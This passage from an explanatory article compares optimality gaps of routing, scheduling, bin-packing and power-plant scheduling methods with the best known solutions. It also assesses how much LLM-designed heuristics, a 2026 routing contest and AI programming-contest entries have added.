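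The XL figures for the four marked solvers are a rough indication. Queiroga and colleagues ran them on default settings, and two hours is a short time for instances this large. HGS-CVRP comes with a notice that its code is not meant for instances with more than about 1,000 customers. Simple adjustments, such as splitting a large instance into smaller ones, might have improved these results a lot. LKH-3 found no valid plan for 10 of the instances.

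The optimum is also unknown for the XL set. The last column measures gaps from the best plan that any of these solvers found for each instance. AILS-II found 93 of those 100 plans, so its 0.07% gap is mostly the difference between its average run and its own best run. The contest later produced slightly better plans for nearly all of the instances, so the true gaps are somewhat larger than the table shows, but not by enough to affect the comparison with OR-Tools.

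The best solver depends on instance size. HGS-CVRP performs best on instances with 100 customers and on the smaller half of the X set, while AILS-II performs best on the larger half and on the XL set. Queiroga and colleagues conclude that maintaining a varied population of plans helps on smaller instances, but that on large ones the time is better spent refining a single plan.

### What a general-purpose tool leaves behind

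Vidal included OR-Tools because companies use it. It can model many kinds of routing problems, but *PyVRP* (Wouda, Lan and Kool, 2024) describes its performance on the standard ones as "far from the state of the art". Its gap also grows with problem size. In the 2026 tests, it was 1.5% at 100 customers, 2.9% on the smaller half of the X set, 5.0% on the larger half and 6.8% on the XL set.

A company with several hundred customers and no unusual constraints could therefore shorten its routes considerably by changing software. On the X set in Vidal's tests, switching from OR-Tools to HGS-CVRP would cut the distance by

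1 − 1.0011 / 1.0401 ≈ 3.7%

On the XL set, a company that switched from OR-Tools to AILS-II, both of which have public code, would cut its total route distance by about 6.3%. After that, a perfect optimizer could save only about another 0.1% on instances like these. A superhuman planner could therefore save the company several per cent or almost nothing, depending on which solver it already uses.

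Extra computing time is a poor substitute for a better algorithm. On the XL set, OR-Tools has an average gap of 6.81%. Keeping the best of all 60 runs, which take 120 hours of processor time per instance, reduces the gap only to 5.54%. A single two-hour run of AILS-II averages 0.07%.

### Time windows and other constraints

Customers often insist on a *time window*, a period within which the visit must begin. Cordeau and colleagues say that adding constraints to the savings rule usually causes a "sharp deterioration" in its plans, and they call the results of a version for time windows disappointing. A merger that saves distance can make the van late for stops further along the route, and the rule cannot undo the merger.

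Better solvers have much smaller gaps. PyVRP is a free package based on hybrid genetic search. During the search, it allows routes that exceed capacity or arrive late, but penalizes them. Wouda and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.22% on the X set and 0.40% on instances with time windows. These averages are not directly comparable, because all the time-window instances had 1,000 customers and most X instances are much smaller. On the one X instance with 1,000 customers, PyVRP's gap was 0.89%, but it ran for 40 minutes there, compared with two hours on each time-window instance.

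PyVRP's *Benchmarks* covers more kinds of problem. In November 2024 the average gap was 0.25% with capacity limits only, 0.62% with time windows, and 1.01% with time windows and several depots. These figures also come from different sets of instances, so they don't measure exactly how much each constraint adds to the gap.

They may also understate the true gaps, since researchers have studied the more complicated problems less, so the best known solutions to those problems are probably weaker. During long runs, PyVRP improved 27 of the 300 best known solutions in the time-window collection. At that time, nobody had improved a best known solution in the X set for nearly two years.

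### Was neural guidance overkill?

Gaps this small leave little room for a cleverer component to make a visible difference. Santana and colleagues tested one in hybrid genetic search, using a neural network that other researchers had trained to predict how likely a good plan is to link any two customers directly. They tried its predictions in two places in the algorithm.

The first was local search, which normally considers only each customer's nearest neighbours. The researchers replaced half of these with the customers that the network rated most likely to be linked. The second was the step that combines two parent plans. After copying a stretch of the first parent, the standard method continues from an arbitrary point in the second, so the next customer may be far away. The modified version continues from a customer related to the last one copied.

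"Related" could mean a high rating from the network, but it could also simply mean close by. The researchers tested both, with ten runs on each X instance and time limits of 24 to 240 seconds:

| Version | Average gap on the X set |
|---|---|
| Standard hybrid genetic search | 0.368% |
| Mixing step guided by distance | 0.302% |
| Mixing step guided by the network, prediction time not counted | 0.299% |
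| Mixing step guided by the network, prediction time counted | 0.317% |

Guiding the mixing step removed nearly a fifth of the remaining gap, whether the guide was plain distance or the network. The network brought no significant benefit in local search, and the gap rose to 0.395% when its prediction time was counted. The pattern was the same on 10,000 instances with 100 customers, where the standard version found the optimum within five seconds in 7,715 instances, compared with 8,105 when distance guided the mixing step and 8,086 when the network did.

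Without the distance version, the experiment would have looked like a success for machine learning. Santana and colleagues make this point and call the network "overkill" for the task. They tested only one type of network, trained on instances with 100 customers, and leave open whether a different design would do better. But even a perfect guide could have gained at most 0.37 percentage points over the standard solver on these instances.

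## Scheduling and packing: where simple rules are close and where they are not

The quality of simple rules varies much more in scheduling than in routing, so results from routing are a poor guide. A one-sentence rule is usually close to optimal when a workshop divides jobs among identical machines. But when each job has its own route through several different machines, equally sensible-sounding rules often produce schedules 50% longer than the best one.

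The usual aim in these workshop problems is to minimize the *makespan*, the time from the start of work until the last job finishes. The makespan replaces cost in the formulas for gap and headroom.

### Sharing jobs among identical machines

The *longest processing time* rule, which Ronald Graham proposed in 1969, sorts jobs from longest to shortest and gives each in turn to the machine with the least work so far.

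Two machines have to process jobs of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours. If each machine gets a 3-hour job and then a 2-hour job, both are busy until hour 5, and the last job runs until hour 7. The best schedule puts the two 3-hour jobs on one machine and the three 2-hour jobs on the other, so both finish at hour 6. The first schedule takes 1/6, or 16.7%, longer than the best one.

With two machines, the rule can never do worse than this. Graham proved that with m machines its makespan is at most

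4/3 − 1/(3m)

times the optimum. That is 7/6 for two machines and approaches 4/3 as the number of machines grows. Della Croce and Scatamacchia (2018), in *Longest Processing Time rule for identical parallel machines revisited*, show that the rule can reach this limit only when there are exactly 2m + 1 jobs, with three on the machine that finishes last and two on each of the others.

With more jobs the guarantee improves quickly. Every machine is busy until the last-finishing job starts, so the rule has wasted no time up to that point. The makespan therefore exceeds the optimum by less than the length of that one job, and no job before it in the sorted list is shorter. If the machine that finishes last has k jobs, and k is at least 3, the gap is at most

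(1/k) × (1 − 1/m)

For the five-job example this gives 1/6. With ten machines and 100 jobs on the one that finishes last, it gives 0.9%.

These are still worst cases, and Della Croce and Scatamacchia say that the rule generally does much better in practice, especially with many jobs. They also improve the guarantee by running the rule three times, twice with some jobs assigned in advance, and keeping the best result. This lowers the worst case for two machines from 7/6 to 9/8. In the example, one of the three runs first puts the three 2-hour jobs on the same machine, which leads to the 6-hour schedule.

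Another simple rule in the same paper, SLACK, takes into account how much the job lengths differ. It beat the longest-first rule on 513 of 780 benchmark instances, tied on 224 and lost on 43. Longest-first is therefore often not optimal, but these counts don't show how much time SLACK saved.

### Packing bins

*Bin packing* is the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. (Assigning computing jobs to servers is a related problem, for which Google uses an AI-written rule.) The *first-fit decreasing* rule sorts the items from largest to smallest and puts each one in the first bin with enough room, opening a new bin only when the item fits in none of the open ones.

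The loss is again small when the items are small. The rule opens its last bin only when an item does not fit in any of the others. If that item takes up 5% of a bin, all the other bins must be more than 95% full, so the rule uses at most about 5% more bins than the optimum, not counting the last one.

Larger items with awkward sizes can cost more. Suppose each bin holds 100 units and the items are:

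- 6 items of 51 units
- 6 items of 27 units
- 6 items of 26 units
- 12 items of 23 units

In one example, bins hold 100 units and the items are six of size 51, six of size 27, six of size 26 and twelve of size 23. First-fit decreasing puts a 27 with each 51, then packs the 26s three to a bin and the 23s four to a bin, using 11 bins. Eight of those bins have 22 units free, one too few for the smallest item. The best packing fills nine bins exactly, six with 51 + 26 + 23 and three with 27 + 27 + 23 + 23, so first-fit decreasing uses 22% more bins than necessary.

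A classic theorem shows that first-fit decreasing never needs more than 11/9 times the optimal number of bins, plus one bin, so large instances cannot be much worse than this one.

### The flow shop

Small items placed last can fill the gaps that earlier choices leave, but only if every item can go anywhere. In a *flow shop*, every job must visit the same machines in the same order. In the most common version, each machine also processes the jobs in the same sequence, so a schedule is an ordered list of jobs.

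Suppose a workshop has to sand and then paint three doors, with one sander and one paint booth:

- A needs 5 hours of sanding and 2 of painting
- B needs 1 hour of sanding and 5 of painting
- C needs 2 hours of sanding and 3 of painting

The *NEH* rule, which Nawaz, Enscore and Ham published in 1983, takes the jobs in order of total work, longest first. It tries each job at every position in the list so far and keeps the best position. Here it starts with A. B goes before A, because that order takes 8 hours and the reverse takes 12. Adding C at the front gives 12 hours, while the middle and the end both give 11, so the finished schedule takes 11 hours. No schedule can beat that, because painting takes 10 hours in total and cannot start before hour 1. Working through the doors in the order A, B, C would take 15 hours.

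NEH is more flexible than the longest-first rule because it can put a new job ahead of those already placed. But once it has placed B ahead of A, it never reverses their order. *Iterated greedy* can, because it repeatedly removes a few jobs from the finished list and reinserts them one at a time in their best positions, as some vehicle routing solvers do. Starting from the 15-hour order, it could reach 11 hours just by removing A and reinserting it.

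Researchers still build on the 1983 rule. According to *Iterative beam search algorithms for the permutation flowshop* (2020), the leading methods for minimizing the makespan are usually forms of iterated greedy that start from an NEH schedule. A standard test is Éric Taillard's 1993 set of 120 random instances. *Exploiting Promising Sub-Sequences of Jobs to solve the No-Wait Flowshop Scheduling Problem* (2019) gives their size as 20 to 500 jobs on 5 to 20 machines.

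### The job shop

In a *job shop*, each job has its own fixed route through the machines. Many factories use a *dispatching rule*, which picks one of the waiting jobs whenever a machine becomes free. Three common rules are:

- *shortest processing time*, which picks the job whose next step is shortest
- *most work remaining*, which picks the job with the most processing time still to come
- *most operations remaining*, which picks the job with the most steps left

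These rules can go badly wrong even with three jobs:

- X needs 3 hours on the lathe, then 6 on the drill
- Y needs 2 hours on the lathe, then 1 on the press
- Z needs 2 hours on the press, then 2 on the lathe

Under the shortest-processing-time rule, Y gets the lathe first because it needs 2 hours and X needs 3. At hour 2, Z arrives from the press and also needs 2 hours, so it goes ahead of X too. X gets the lathe at hour 4, reaches the drill at hour 7 and finishes at hour 13. This schedule is 44% longer than the shortest possible one, which puts X first and finishes everything by hour 9. No schedule can be shorter than that because X alone takes 9 hours.

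The lathe was never idle while work was waiting, and each choice looked reasonable at the time. But the drill stood idle for seven hours, and no later choice could make up for that, because only job X needed the drill. Early choices can block later ones in this way at every machine, and a delay at one machine can leave the next one idle.

The most-work-remaining rule would have put X first and found the best schedule here, but it too does badly on larger instances. The table shows average gaps on four instance sizes from Taillard's job shop benchmark, which has 80 instances with up to 100 jobs and 20 machines, according to *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025).

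| Rule | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 20 jobs, 20 machines | 30 jobs, 20 machines | 50 jobs, 15 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest processing time | 56.9% | 65.3% | 67.3% | 51.4% |
| Most work remaining | 54.3% | 62.8% | 67.7% | 40.9% |
| Most operations remaining | 41.4% | 44.4% | 54.6% | 30.2% |
| Learned rule | 28.0% | 31.5% | 34.2% | 22.4% |

The first three columns come from *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling* (2024) and measure gaps from the best known solutions. The last column comes from *Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and averages results over ten instances, all with proven optimal solutions.

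These gaps are far larger than those of comparable rules in routing. The savings rule was about 7% above the best known solutions on a standard vehicle routing benchmark. The smallest gap here is 30%, for the best of the three fixed rules on the size that suits it best, which is equivalent to headroom of 23%. The largest gap, 67%, means a perfect schedule would take 40% less time.

The learned rule is a neural network that picks the next job. The version in the last column was trained differently from the one in the other three. It beats all three fixed rules at every size but still leaves a gap of more than 20%, probably partly because, like them, it chooses one job at a time and never revises earlier choices.

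*Constraint programming* treats the start times as unknowns and works out how each requirement restricts them. For example, if a solver tries to finish the three jobs above within 9 hours, it can deduce that drilling must start by hour 3, so X must have the lathe at hour 0. When deduction is not enough, the solver tries a choice and reverses it if it leads to a contradiction. *A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling* (2021) calls OR-Tools, which includes a constraint programming solver called CP-SAT, the best tool on the market for job shops. In vehicle routing, however, OR-Tools lagged well behind the specialist solvers.

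Researchers have already found optimal schedules for the ten instances in the last column. A superhuman scheduler could therefore do much better than the dispatching rules on these instances, but it could not find schedules shorter than the best ones already known.

Better optimization may gain less in a real factory than on random benchmarks. *SLAB* (2026) studies factories that make prefabricated building modules, with compulsory waits between some steps. Across 50 orders, schedules built with the shortest-processing-time rule averaged 265.1 hours. CP-SAT started from those schedules and reduced the average to 257.5 hours after one minute and 253.4 after five, a reduction of 4.4%. On another set of 20 orders, it reduced the average by only 2.0% in five minutes.

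Those savings are a minimum estimate of what is possible, since the solver was still finding improvements between the first minute and the fifth. The choice of rule mattered more than the solver. Schedules from the most-work-remaining rule took 18% longer than those from the shortest-processing-time rule on the first set and 20% longer on the second. Most work remaining had done as well or better on most of the benchmark sizes in the table, so a factory that picked its rule from published benchmarks could easily pick the wrong one.

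Factories have a practical reason to keep using dispatching rules. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that new jobs arrive and machines break down, and that a constraint program needs updating and solving again after each change. A dispatching rule just picks the next job from those waiting.

### Scheduling power plants

Every day, grid operators solve a scheduling problem in which cutting costs by a fraction of 1% saves a significant amount of money. In *unit commitment*, they decide which power plants will run each hour and how much each will produce, to meet forecast demand at the lowest cost. Plants cost money to start, cannot run below a minimum output, and need time to change output or restart. Early choices matter here too, because a plant shut down at night may be unavailable for the morning peak.

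*On Mixed Integer Programming Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson, 2018) describes a typical day-ahead problem as covering 36 to 48 hours and hundreds to thousands of plants. Operators often have up to three hours for the whole process, but checking data and results takes up much of that time, so they want the schedule within 10 to 15 minutes.

Until the mid-2000s, US grid operators relied on *Lagrangian relaxation*. This method sets a trial electricity price for each hour and calculates separately for each plant whether running at those prices would be profitable. It then raises the price in hours with too little power, lowers it in hours with too much, and repeats the calculation. Treating the plants separately keeps the calculation manageable.

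The method has trouble because a plant is either on or off. Suppose demand is 100 MW for one hour and there are two identical plants, each of which can supply 100 MW at $20 per MWh plus $1,000 to start up. At any price below $30 per MWh neither plant would run, and at any price above $30 both would. Since no price makes exactly one of them run, the method needs extra rules to repair the schedule, and the repaired schedule may not be the cheapest.

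Mixed-integer programming represents each on/off decision as a 0 or a 1 and schedules all the plants together. It uses branch-and-cut, as the Korean tour computation did, so it also produces a lower bound. For years it was too slow for this job. Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott describe how that changed at PJM, which runs a large wholesale electricity market in the eastern United States. On a test case with 593 plants, version 7.1 of the commercial solver CPLEX did not get within 0.1% of its lower bound in 30 minutes. Version 9.0 did so in 386 seconds on the same computer.

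PJM began using the new method in August 2004, and California's operator followed in 2009. Faster algorithms had made it practical to look for cheaper schedules. Simplifying the problem also helped. In a seven-day test, longer time steps for the later days cut the running time from 1,348 to 307 seconds and changed the cost by only 0.03%.

### What the switch saved

The new method did not always find a cheaper schedule. In one of PJM's day-ahead test cases, with 885 plants, the two methods' total costs were within about 0.02% of each other. In another test, which planned seven days of reserve capacity, the old method, Lagrangian relaxation, produced a schedule costing $119.0 million, 19% more than the new method's $99.9 million. Streiffert and colleagues say that the two methods' costs are usually much closer and that a more sophisticated version of Lagrangian relaxation might have avoided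 the problem.

Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren made a more systematic comparison in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*. They used market data for 276 plants in New England and solved a simplified version of the problem to optimality. Eleven schedules from Lagrangian relaxation cost 0.53% to 1.82% more than the one-day optimum of $8.07 million, a difference of $43,000 to $147,000. The researchers used a textbook version of the method without fine-tuning, so an operator's own software may have done better.

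Ireland's market operator, SEMO, compared the methods using its own market software. Its *Solver Choice in the SEM* (2010) covers 154 trading days, and a 2011 presentation with the same title gives the average savings. Mixed-integer programming produced cheaper schedules on 83% of the days, and on those days it saved an average of 0.59%, or €35,356 a day. It used nearly all the available hydroelectric energy, while Lagrangian relaxation left more of it unused. Neither method's schedules were necessarily optimal, because SEMO stopped the mixed-integer solver once it was within 1% of its lower bound or ran out of time. On 24 of the days, it was still not within 1% after half an hour.

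Cheaper production did not always lower consumers' costs. Consumers would have paid more under the new method on 57% of the days, and over all 154 days their costs would have risen by a net €25.8 million. The software minimizes production costs, but changing the schedule can also change the market price that consumers pay for all their electricity. However, the new method reduced consumer costs in 10 of 13 later comparisons on live market data.

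Sioshansi and colleagues found that small gaps also affect individual plants' profits, which could differ greatly between schedules with nearly the same total cost, even when the schedule was a minuscule fraction of a per cent from optimal. According to Streiffert and colleagues, a schedule even 1% from optimal would not stand up to market participants' scrutiny, but 0.1% is acceptable for the day-ahead market. A 0.1% gap was still about $260,000 in the two-day test with 593 plants, partly because the total includes buyers' bids as well as production costs.

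Estimates of the total savings vary widely. Shortly before its switch, PJM predicted that the new software would save customers $56 million. According to *Power System Operator in Mexico Reveals Millions in Savings*, Mexico's grid operator attributes savings of $2.2 million a year in 2013 and 2014 to better plant management after a similar change. For the whole United States, Knueven and colleagues cite O'Neill's 2017 estimate of $5 billion a year.

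The $5 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the measured gaps. If the switch saved 0.59%, as on the better Irish days, total costs would have to be about $850 billion a year, far more than American power plants cost to run. Either the old schedules were much worse than these tests suggest, or the estimate includes benefits beyond finding a cheaper solution to the same problem. Streiffert and colleagues report such a benefit at PJM, where the new method made it easier to model transmission limits and plants that combine gas and steam turbines, so PJM could base its schedules on a more accurate model of its grid.

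## What AI-designed algorithms have added

People designed almost all of the algorithms behind the gaps reported so far. Language models have begun to rewrite parts of the best routing solvers, and in early 2026 two teams entered solvers with AI-written parts in an open contest. The results show directly how much AI can add to decades of expert work on the problem.

An *LLM-designed heuristic* is an optimization procedure whose code was written or evolved by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In the contest, the models wrote only a few components of an expert-built solver and did not change the rest.

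### How a language model evolves a heuristic

AILS-II, the best solver on large vehicle routing instances, needs a rule for choosing which customers to remove from a plan and reinsert. Xie, Zhu and colleagues, in *LLM-Driven Automated Algorithm Design for Large-scale VRP*, describe how a language model can write one:

1. Researchers write a first rule by hand, describe the task, and specify what the code receives and must return.
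2. A program picks one or more of the existing rules, favouring those with good scores, and asks the model to combine or change them.
3. The program puts the new rule into the solver, runs the solver on a set of training instances, and records the average result as the rule's score.
4. It adds the new rule to the collection, drops weak ones, and goes back to step 2.

Running the solver to test new code can take far longer than writing the code. In *A Three-Tier Cooperative Search Framework with LLM-Evolved Components*, An, Chen and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write about 200 versions of each component and tested each version for an hour. The tests started from plans that AILS-II had already improved for five days, because the researchers wanted components that could still find savings when few were left. Once they had chosen a component, the solver could run without the language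 model.

The resulting rules are fairly simple. The best removal rule that An and colleagues found starts from one customer and works outwards along the route, removing the stops after and before it in turn. If the route has too few stops, the rule removes the rest from other routes. This was new to AILS-II, but it resembles the rule in SISRs, a human-designed solver that already removed runs of consecutive customers.

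### The rules of the contest

CVRPLib, a public library of vehicle routing benchmarks, opened a 30-day contest on 12 January 2026 to find the shortest plans for the 100 instances of the XL set. Teams could practise on similar instances beforehand, but the organizers kept the real ones secret until the start.

Teams could use as much computing as they wanted. The website checked every plan automatically and published its total distance but not its routes, so rivals could not build on it. A team scored a point for each day its plan remained the best for an instance, plus five points for holding the record at the end.

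The organizers made the starting solutions hard to beat by using the best plan for each instance from their earlier runs of eight solvers. Each solver had run for five processor-days on each instance, or about 4,000 processor-days in all.

### What thirty days of competition saved

According to Queiroga and colleagues, 19 teams entered and submitted 1,932 improvements, but only seven teams ever held a record. Across the 100 instances, the final plans were 0% to 0.419% shorter than the starting solutions. The published figures give an average improvement of 0.085% and a median of 0.070%. Only five instances improved by 0.2% or more.

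The average improvement was 0.113% on the larger half of the set and 0.057% on the smaller half, but size was not the only factor. The largest improvement came on an instance with 9,570 customers and about 175 stops per route, where the distance fell from 106,791 to 106,344. On another with 7,352 customers but only about five stops per route, it fell by just 0.007%. The two largest improvements were both on instances with very long routes, where AILS-II had not found the best starting plan. The only instance that nobody improved has 1,093 customers, and its starting plan may well be optimal.

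These percentages are a minimum estimate of the headroom in the starting solutions. If the starting plan costs C₀ and the final plan costs C₁, the optimum cannot be above C₁, so

(C₀ − OPT) / C₀ ≥ (C₀ − C₁) / C₀

The right-hand side averages 0.085%, but the left-hand side is unknown because exact solvers cannot handle instances this large. Teams took records from each other less often in the second half of the contest. This suggests that little improvement was left to find, but it could also mean that all the teams, most of which built on AILS-II, were stuck on similar solutions.

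A company would not normally spend 40 processor-days on one plan. A single two-hour run of AILS-II averaged 0.07% above the starting solutions, which left room for improvement of at least about 0.15%.

### The teams and their computing budgets

Six teams held at least one record at the end:

| Team | Score | Final records | Method | Computing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptVerse-CityU | 1,800 | 51 | AILS-II, HGS-CVRP and FILO2 sharing their best plans, with some LLM-designed components | Up to 42,600 processor-days |
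| TQrouting | 904 | 27 | Machine learning to split up instances, combined with genetic and local search | No total; up to 15 cloud machines and two laptops |
| Sub-Appro | 267 | 6 | AILS-II with an LLM-designed removal rule | No total; planned about 240 hours per instance |
| AILSII+ | 156 | 8 | AILS-II rewritten in a faster programming language | No total; laptops, then a cluster of 104 machines |
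| AILS-HGS | 104 | 4 | AILS-II, then HGS-CVRP on parts of the plan | About 239 processor-hours |
| Galileo | 76 | 3 | An extended version of FILO2 | Up to 100 cloud machines, with a $10,000 budget |

The winning team, from Huawei and City University of Hong Kong, used up to 426 processor-days per instance, about 85 times what the organizers had given each solver. It ran 17 versions of three solvers. Some versions searched alone for up to 20 days, while others kept restarting from the best plan any of them had found.

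Computing power mattered less than this might suggest. AILS-HGS, a one-person team, used about ten processor-days in total, roughly 1/4,000 of what the winner used, and still finished with four records. Before the contest, CVRPLib predicted that extra processors would help only up to a point, and that a worse method would eventually stop improving however many it used.

### How much the language models contributed

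The two teams with LLM-designed components finished first and third and held 57 of the 99 final records. Queiroga and colleagues call the approach promising because of this result.

It is unclear how many of those records are due to the language models. The winner also used far more computing time than any rival that reported a total, and An and colleagues do not report a run of the same system without the AI-written components. Versions with those components used at most 120 of the 426 processor-days spent on each instance.

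An and colleagues do give an "improvement ratio" for each version in six periods of the contest. The ratios for a period don't add up to 100%, so they cannot be read as shares of the total, but they give some idea of which versions helped most:

- In the first two days, the two versions with an AI-written rule for accepting new plans had the highest ratios.
- From day 3 to day 12, the highest ratio belonged to HGS-CVRP, which people had designed. Long runs of unmodified AILS-II came second.
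- From day 13 to day 18, ordinary AILS-II did best, restarting each day from the best plan so far.
- From day 19 to day 24, the version with the AI-written removal rule led.
- In the last six days, a human-tuned version of AILS-II led.

The AI-written components seem to have helped, especially in gaining an early lead, which was worth many points under the scoring rules. But even if every improvement by every team were due to the language models, they would have shortened the plans by an average of only 0.085%.

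### Smaller tests with a fairer comparison

Tests that change one component and keep the computing time fixed give a clearer answer. *Enhancing CVRP Solver through LLM-driven Automatic Heuristic Design* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one on the X set. (All four researchers also belonged to one of the two contest teams that used language models.) OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote removal rules for the AILS method in up to 1,000 calls. The best rule picks a random customer and removes others within a circle around it, widening the circle until it has removed enough customers.

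AILS-II had an average gap of 0.0702%, and the solver with the evolved rule had 0.0672%. The evolved rule was significantly better on nine of the 100 instances, significantly worse on one, and not significantly different on the rest. A simple hand-written rule that removes nearby customers achieved half of the improvement, with a gap of 0.0687%. Ten larger instances, with 3,000 to 30,000 customers, left more room for improvement, and the evolved rule led to new best known solutions for eight of them.

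The findings were similar with a much newer model. In *Revisiting Learning to Delegate*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, to write a rule for picking groups of routes. Their method starts with a complete plan, uses the rule to pick a group, and has a standard solver reoptimize only those routes. It keeps the result if it is shorter, then picks another group.

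It made 157 proposals in about 22 hours, for roughly $110. The researchers selected the program that did best on a separate set of instances. They compared it with two neural networks trained for the same job and with a simple hand-written rule, which groups routes whose centres are close together and prioritizes the areas it has tried least. The table shows how much each method shortened the starting plan in the same time, with Helsgaun's LKH as the solver.

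| Instances | GPT-6 Astra's rule | Hand-written rule | Better neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training, 500 customers | 5.20% | 5.27% | 5.37% |
| New type, 500 customers | 7.51% | 7.55% | 7.27% |
| New type, 1,000 customers | 4.10% | 4.06% | 3.73% |
| New type, 2,000 customers | 2.71% | 2.70% | 2.22% |

On the new types of instance, the AI-written rule clearly beat the neural networks, but the difference between it and the hand-written rule was too small to be meaningful. On the familiar type, it was slightly worse than all the other methods. Two more of GPT-6 Astra's programs did a little better, beating the hand-written rule by up to 0.19 percentage points, but Wang and colleagues added them only after looking at the test results.

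This is much like the earlier experiment in which plain distance guided hybrid genetic search as well as a neural network did. When a simple rule already achieves most of the possible improvement, a cleverer designer tends to find another rule that is about as good.

Weaker algorithms leave more room for improvement. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Joint Evolution of Coupled Heuristics Components for Routing Optimization*, had a language model redesign two interdependent parts of guided local search, a method that escapes from poor plans by penalizing some of the links between stops. On 12 vehicle routing instances with fewer than 200 customers, the average gap fell from 6.24% to 1.69%, but specialist solvers average well under 0.1% on instances of about that size.

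### Better plans or faster ones

A solver can also improve by reaching a good plan sooner. CVRPLib's organizers accept that, in practice, getting within about 0.5% of the optimum quickly is usually more useful than getting even closer slowly.

In *PyVRP+*, Malik, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to redesign three parts of the free solver PyVRP. In runs of about 9 seconds, the new version cut routing costs by 0.33% on problems with capacity limits only. On problems with time windows, it cut costs by 2.70% and shortened the average run from 17.0 to 14.7 seconds.

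The redesign's 2.70% saving is far larger than anything in the contest, but the original PyVRP would probably have found most of it with more time. When run for two hours, the original came within 0.40% of the best known solutions on large time-window instances. The redesign mainly found the saving sooner, which could still be worth a lot to a company that must replan its routes while drivers wait.

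The effect on running time varied with the problem. Where the planner could choose which customers to serve, the average running time fell from 7.9 to 4.2 seconds and costs fell by 2.48%. Where each stop could be at any of several places, costs fell by 2.01% but the running time rose from 0.9 to 1.9 seconds.

Designing each component took three to four hours and cost $15 to $20 in calls to the language model, while Malik and colleagues estimate that an expert would need weeks. When the researchers dropped the prompt's instructions to diagnose weaknesses and state a hypothesis before writing code, the evolved component for choosing parent plans raised costs by 2.05% on problems with several depots and time windows.

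Some AI-designed programs are slow as well as less accurate. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) reports that HeuriGym, a system that lets models write, run and revise whole programs, came within 3.73% of PyVRP's cost on random instances with 500 customers but took 570 seconds. Another LLM-based method had gaps of 22% to 56% on smaller instances and could not produce valid routes for 500 customers.

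### Inventory, queues and data centres

Most of these experiments gave the language model a small part of an existing solver. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) instead asked models to write a complete algorithm from a single problem description. The models had a tool for running code but no hints about what a good solution looks like. The problems came from three mature areas: managing stock, directing work through queues, and choosing which products to offer.

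The strongest model was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, released in July 2026. Baek compared its algorithms, instance by instance, with the best method in earlier papers:

| Problem | Best earlier method | Instances | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering from two suppliers | Exact optimum | 6 | −0.03% |
| Small queueing network | Exact optimum | 6 | 0.00% |
| Stock control where shortages lose sales | Exact optimum or a tuned rule | 19 | 1.27% |
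| Production line where jobs revisit machines | Neural network trained for each instance | 6 | 5.00% |
| Stock in a warehouse and the shops it supplies | Tuned rule with a fixed stock target | 2 | 11.21% |

The model improved on the earlier method where that method was weaker. Where the earlier method was already optimal, the model could only match it, and came very close to doing so. The 11% figure comes from only two instances, so it is weak evidence about warehouses in general.

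The new algorithms mostly adapted known ideas, and the two that Baek examined closely contained no major new principle. Baek could not rule out that the benchmarks had appeared in the model's training data, but also tested the algorithms on new instances. Results improved sharply between gpt-5.1, from November 2025, and gpt-5.6-sol, less than eight months later, so anyone judging by older models is likely to underestimate what AI can design.

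AI-designed heuristics are also in everyday use. Google's AlphaEvolve, which evolves code much like the loop described above, produced a rule that helps assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has spare processing power, no other job can use that power. According to Google, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. This is a saving over Google's previous method, so it does not show the optimality gap, which is how far the rule falls short of a perfect one.

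AlphaEvolve has also set records in mathematics, where even a tiny improvement on the best known solution can count as a discovery. CVRPLib's organizers mention a faster way to multiply complex matrices and progress on 13 other problems. They add that, within weeks, researchers using FICO Xpress, a conventional commercial solver, beat AlphaEvolve's results in four cases. AlphaEvolve had improved on the previous records in those cases, but its results were not the best possible.

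### Against human programmers

Programming contests compare AI and human designers more directly, although a ranking does not measure how much better the winning solution is. AI did badly in one such contest in late 2025. Danassis and Goel (2025), in *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, asked language models to write programs that each run a small delivery company. The companies bid for parcels, with each parcel going to the lowest bidder, and then plan routes for their vehicles. The most profitable company wins the contest.

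A good bid depends on more than the cost of one delivery. Accepting a parcel at a loss can pay if it leaves the van well placed to collect others cheaply. Rivals can also watch each bid and adjust their own.

The researchers entered 40 AI-written programs in 12 tournaments against 12 programs that graduate students had written for a course in 2020 and five simpler ones from the university's laboratory. The students' programs took the top five places in all 12 tournaments, and simple baseline programs beat 33 of the 40 AI-written ones. When the researchers asked the best-performing model to improve the winning student's code, the revised program dropped to tenth place.

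The models included GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all older than the weakest model in Baek's study. Newer systems have done far better in other contests, so these results are probably out of date.

AtCoder, a Japanese competition site, runs *heuristic contests*, in which programmers write code to find the best solutions they can to a new optimization problem. At its 2025 world finals, an OpenAI model led for most of the ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. An AI agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI later won one of the site's regular heuristic contests against 804 human participants, using $1,300 of computing. At the 2026 world finals, an OpenAI model beat top human programmers, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

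A good designer matters more in these contests than on the XL set. The problem is new and time is short, so nobody can start from a solver that experts have refined for decades. Even strong entries can therefore leave a lot of room for improvement.

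## Why gains shrink on some problems and not on others

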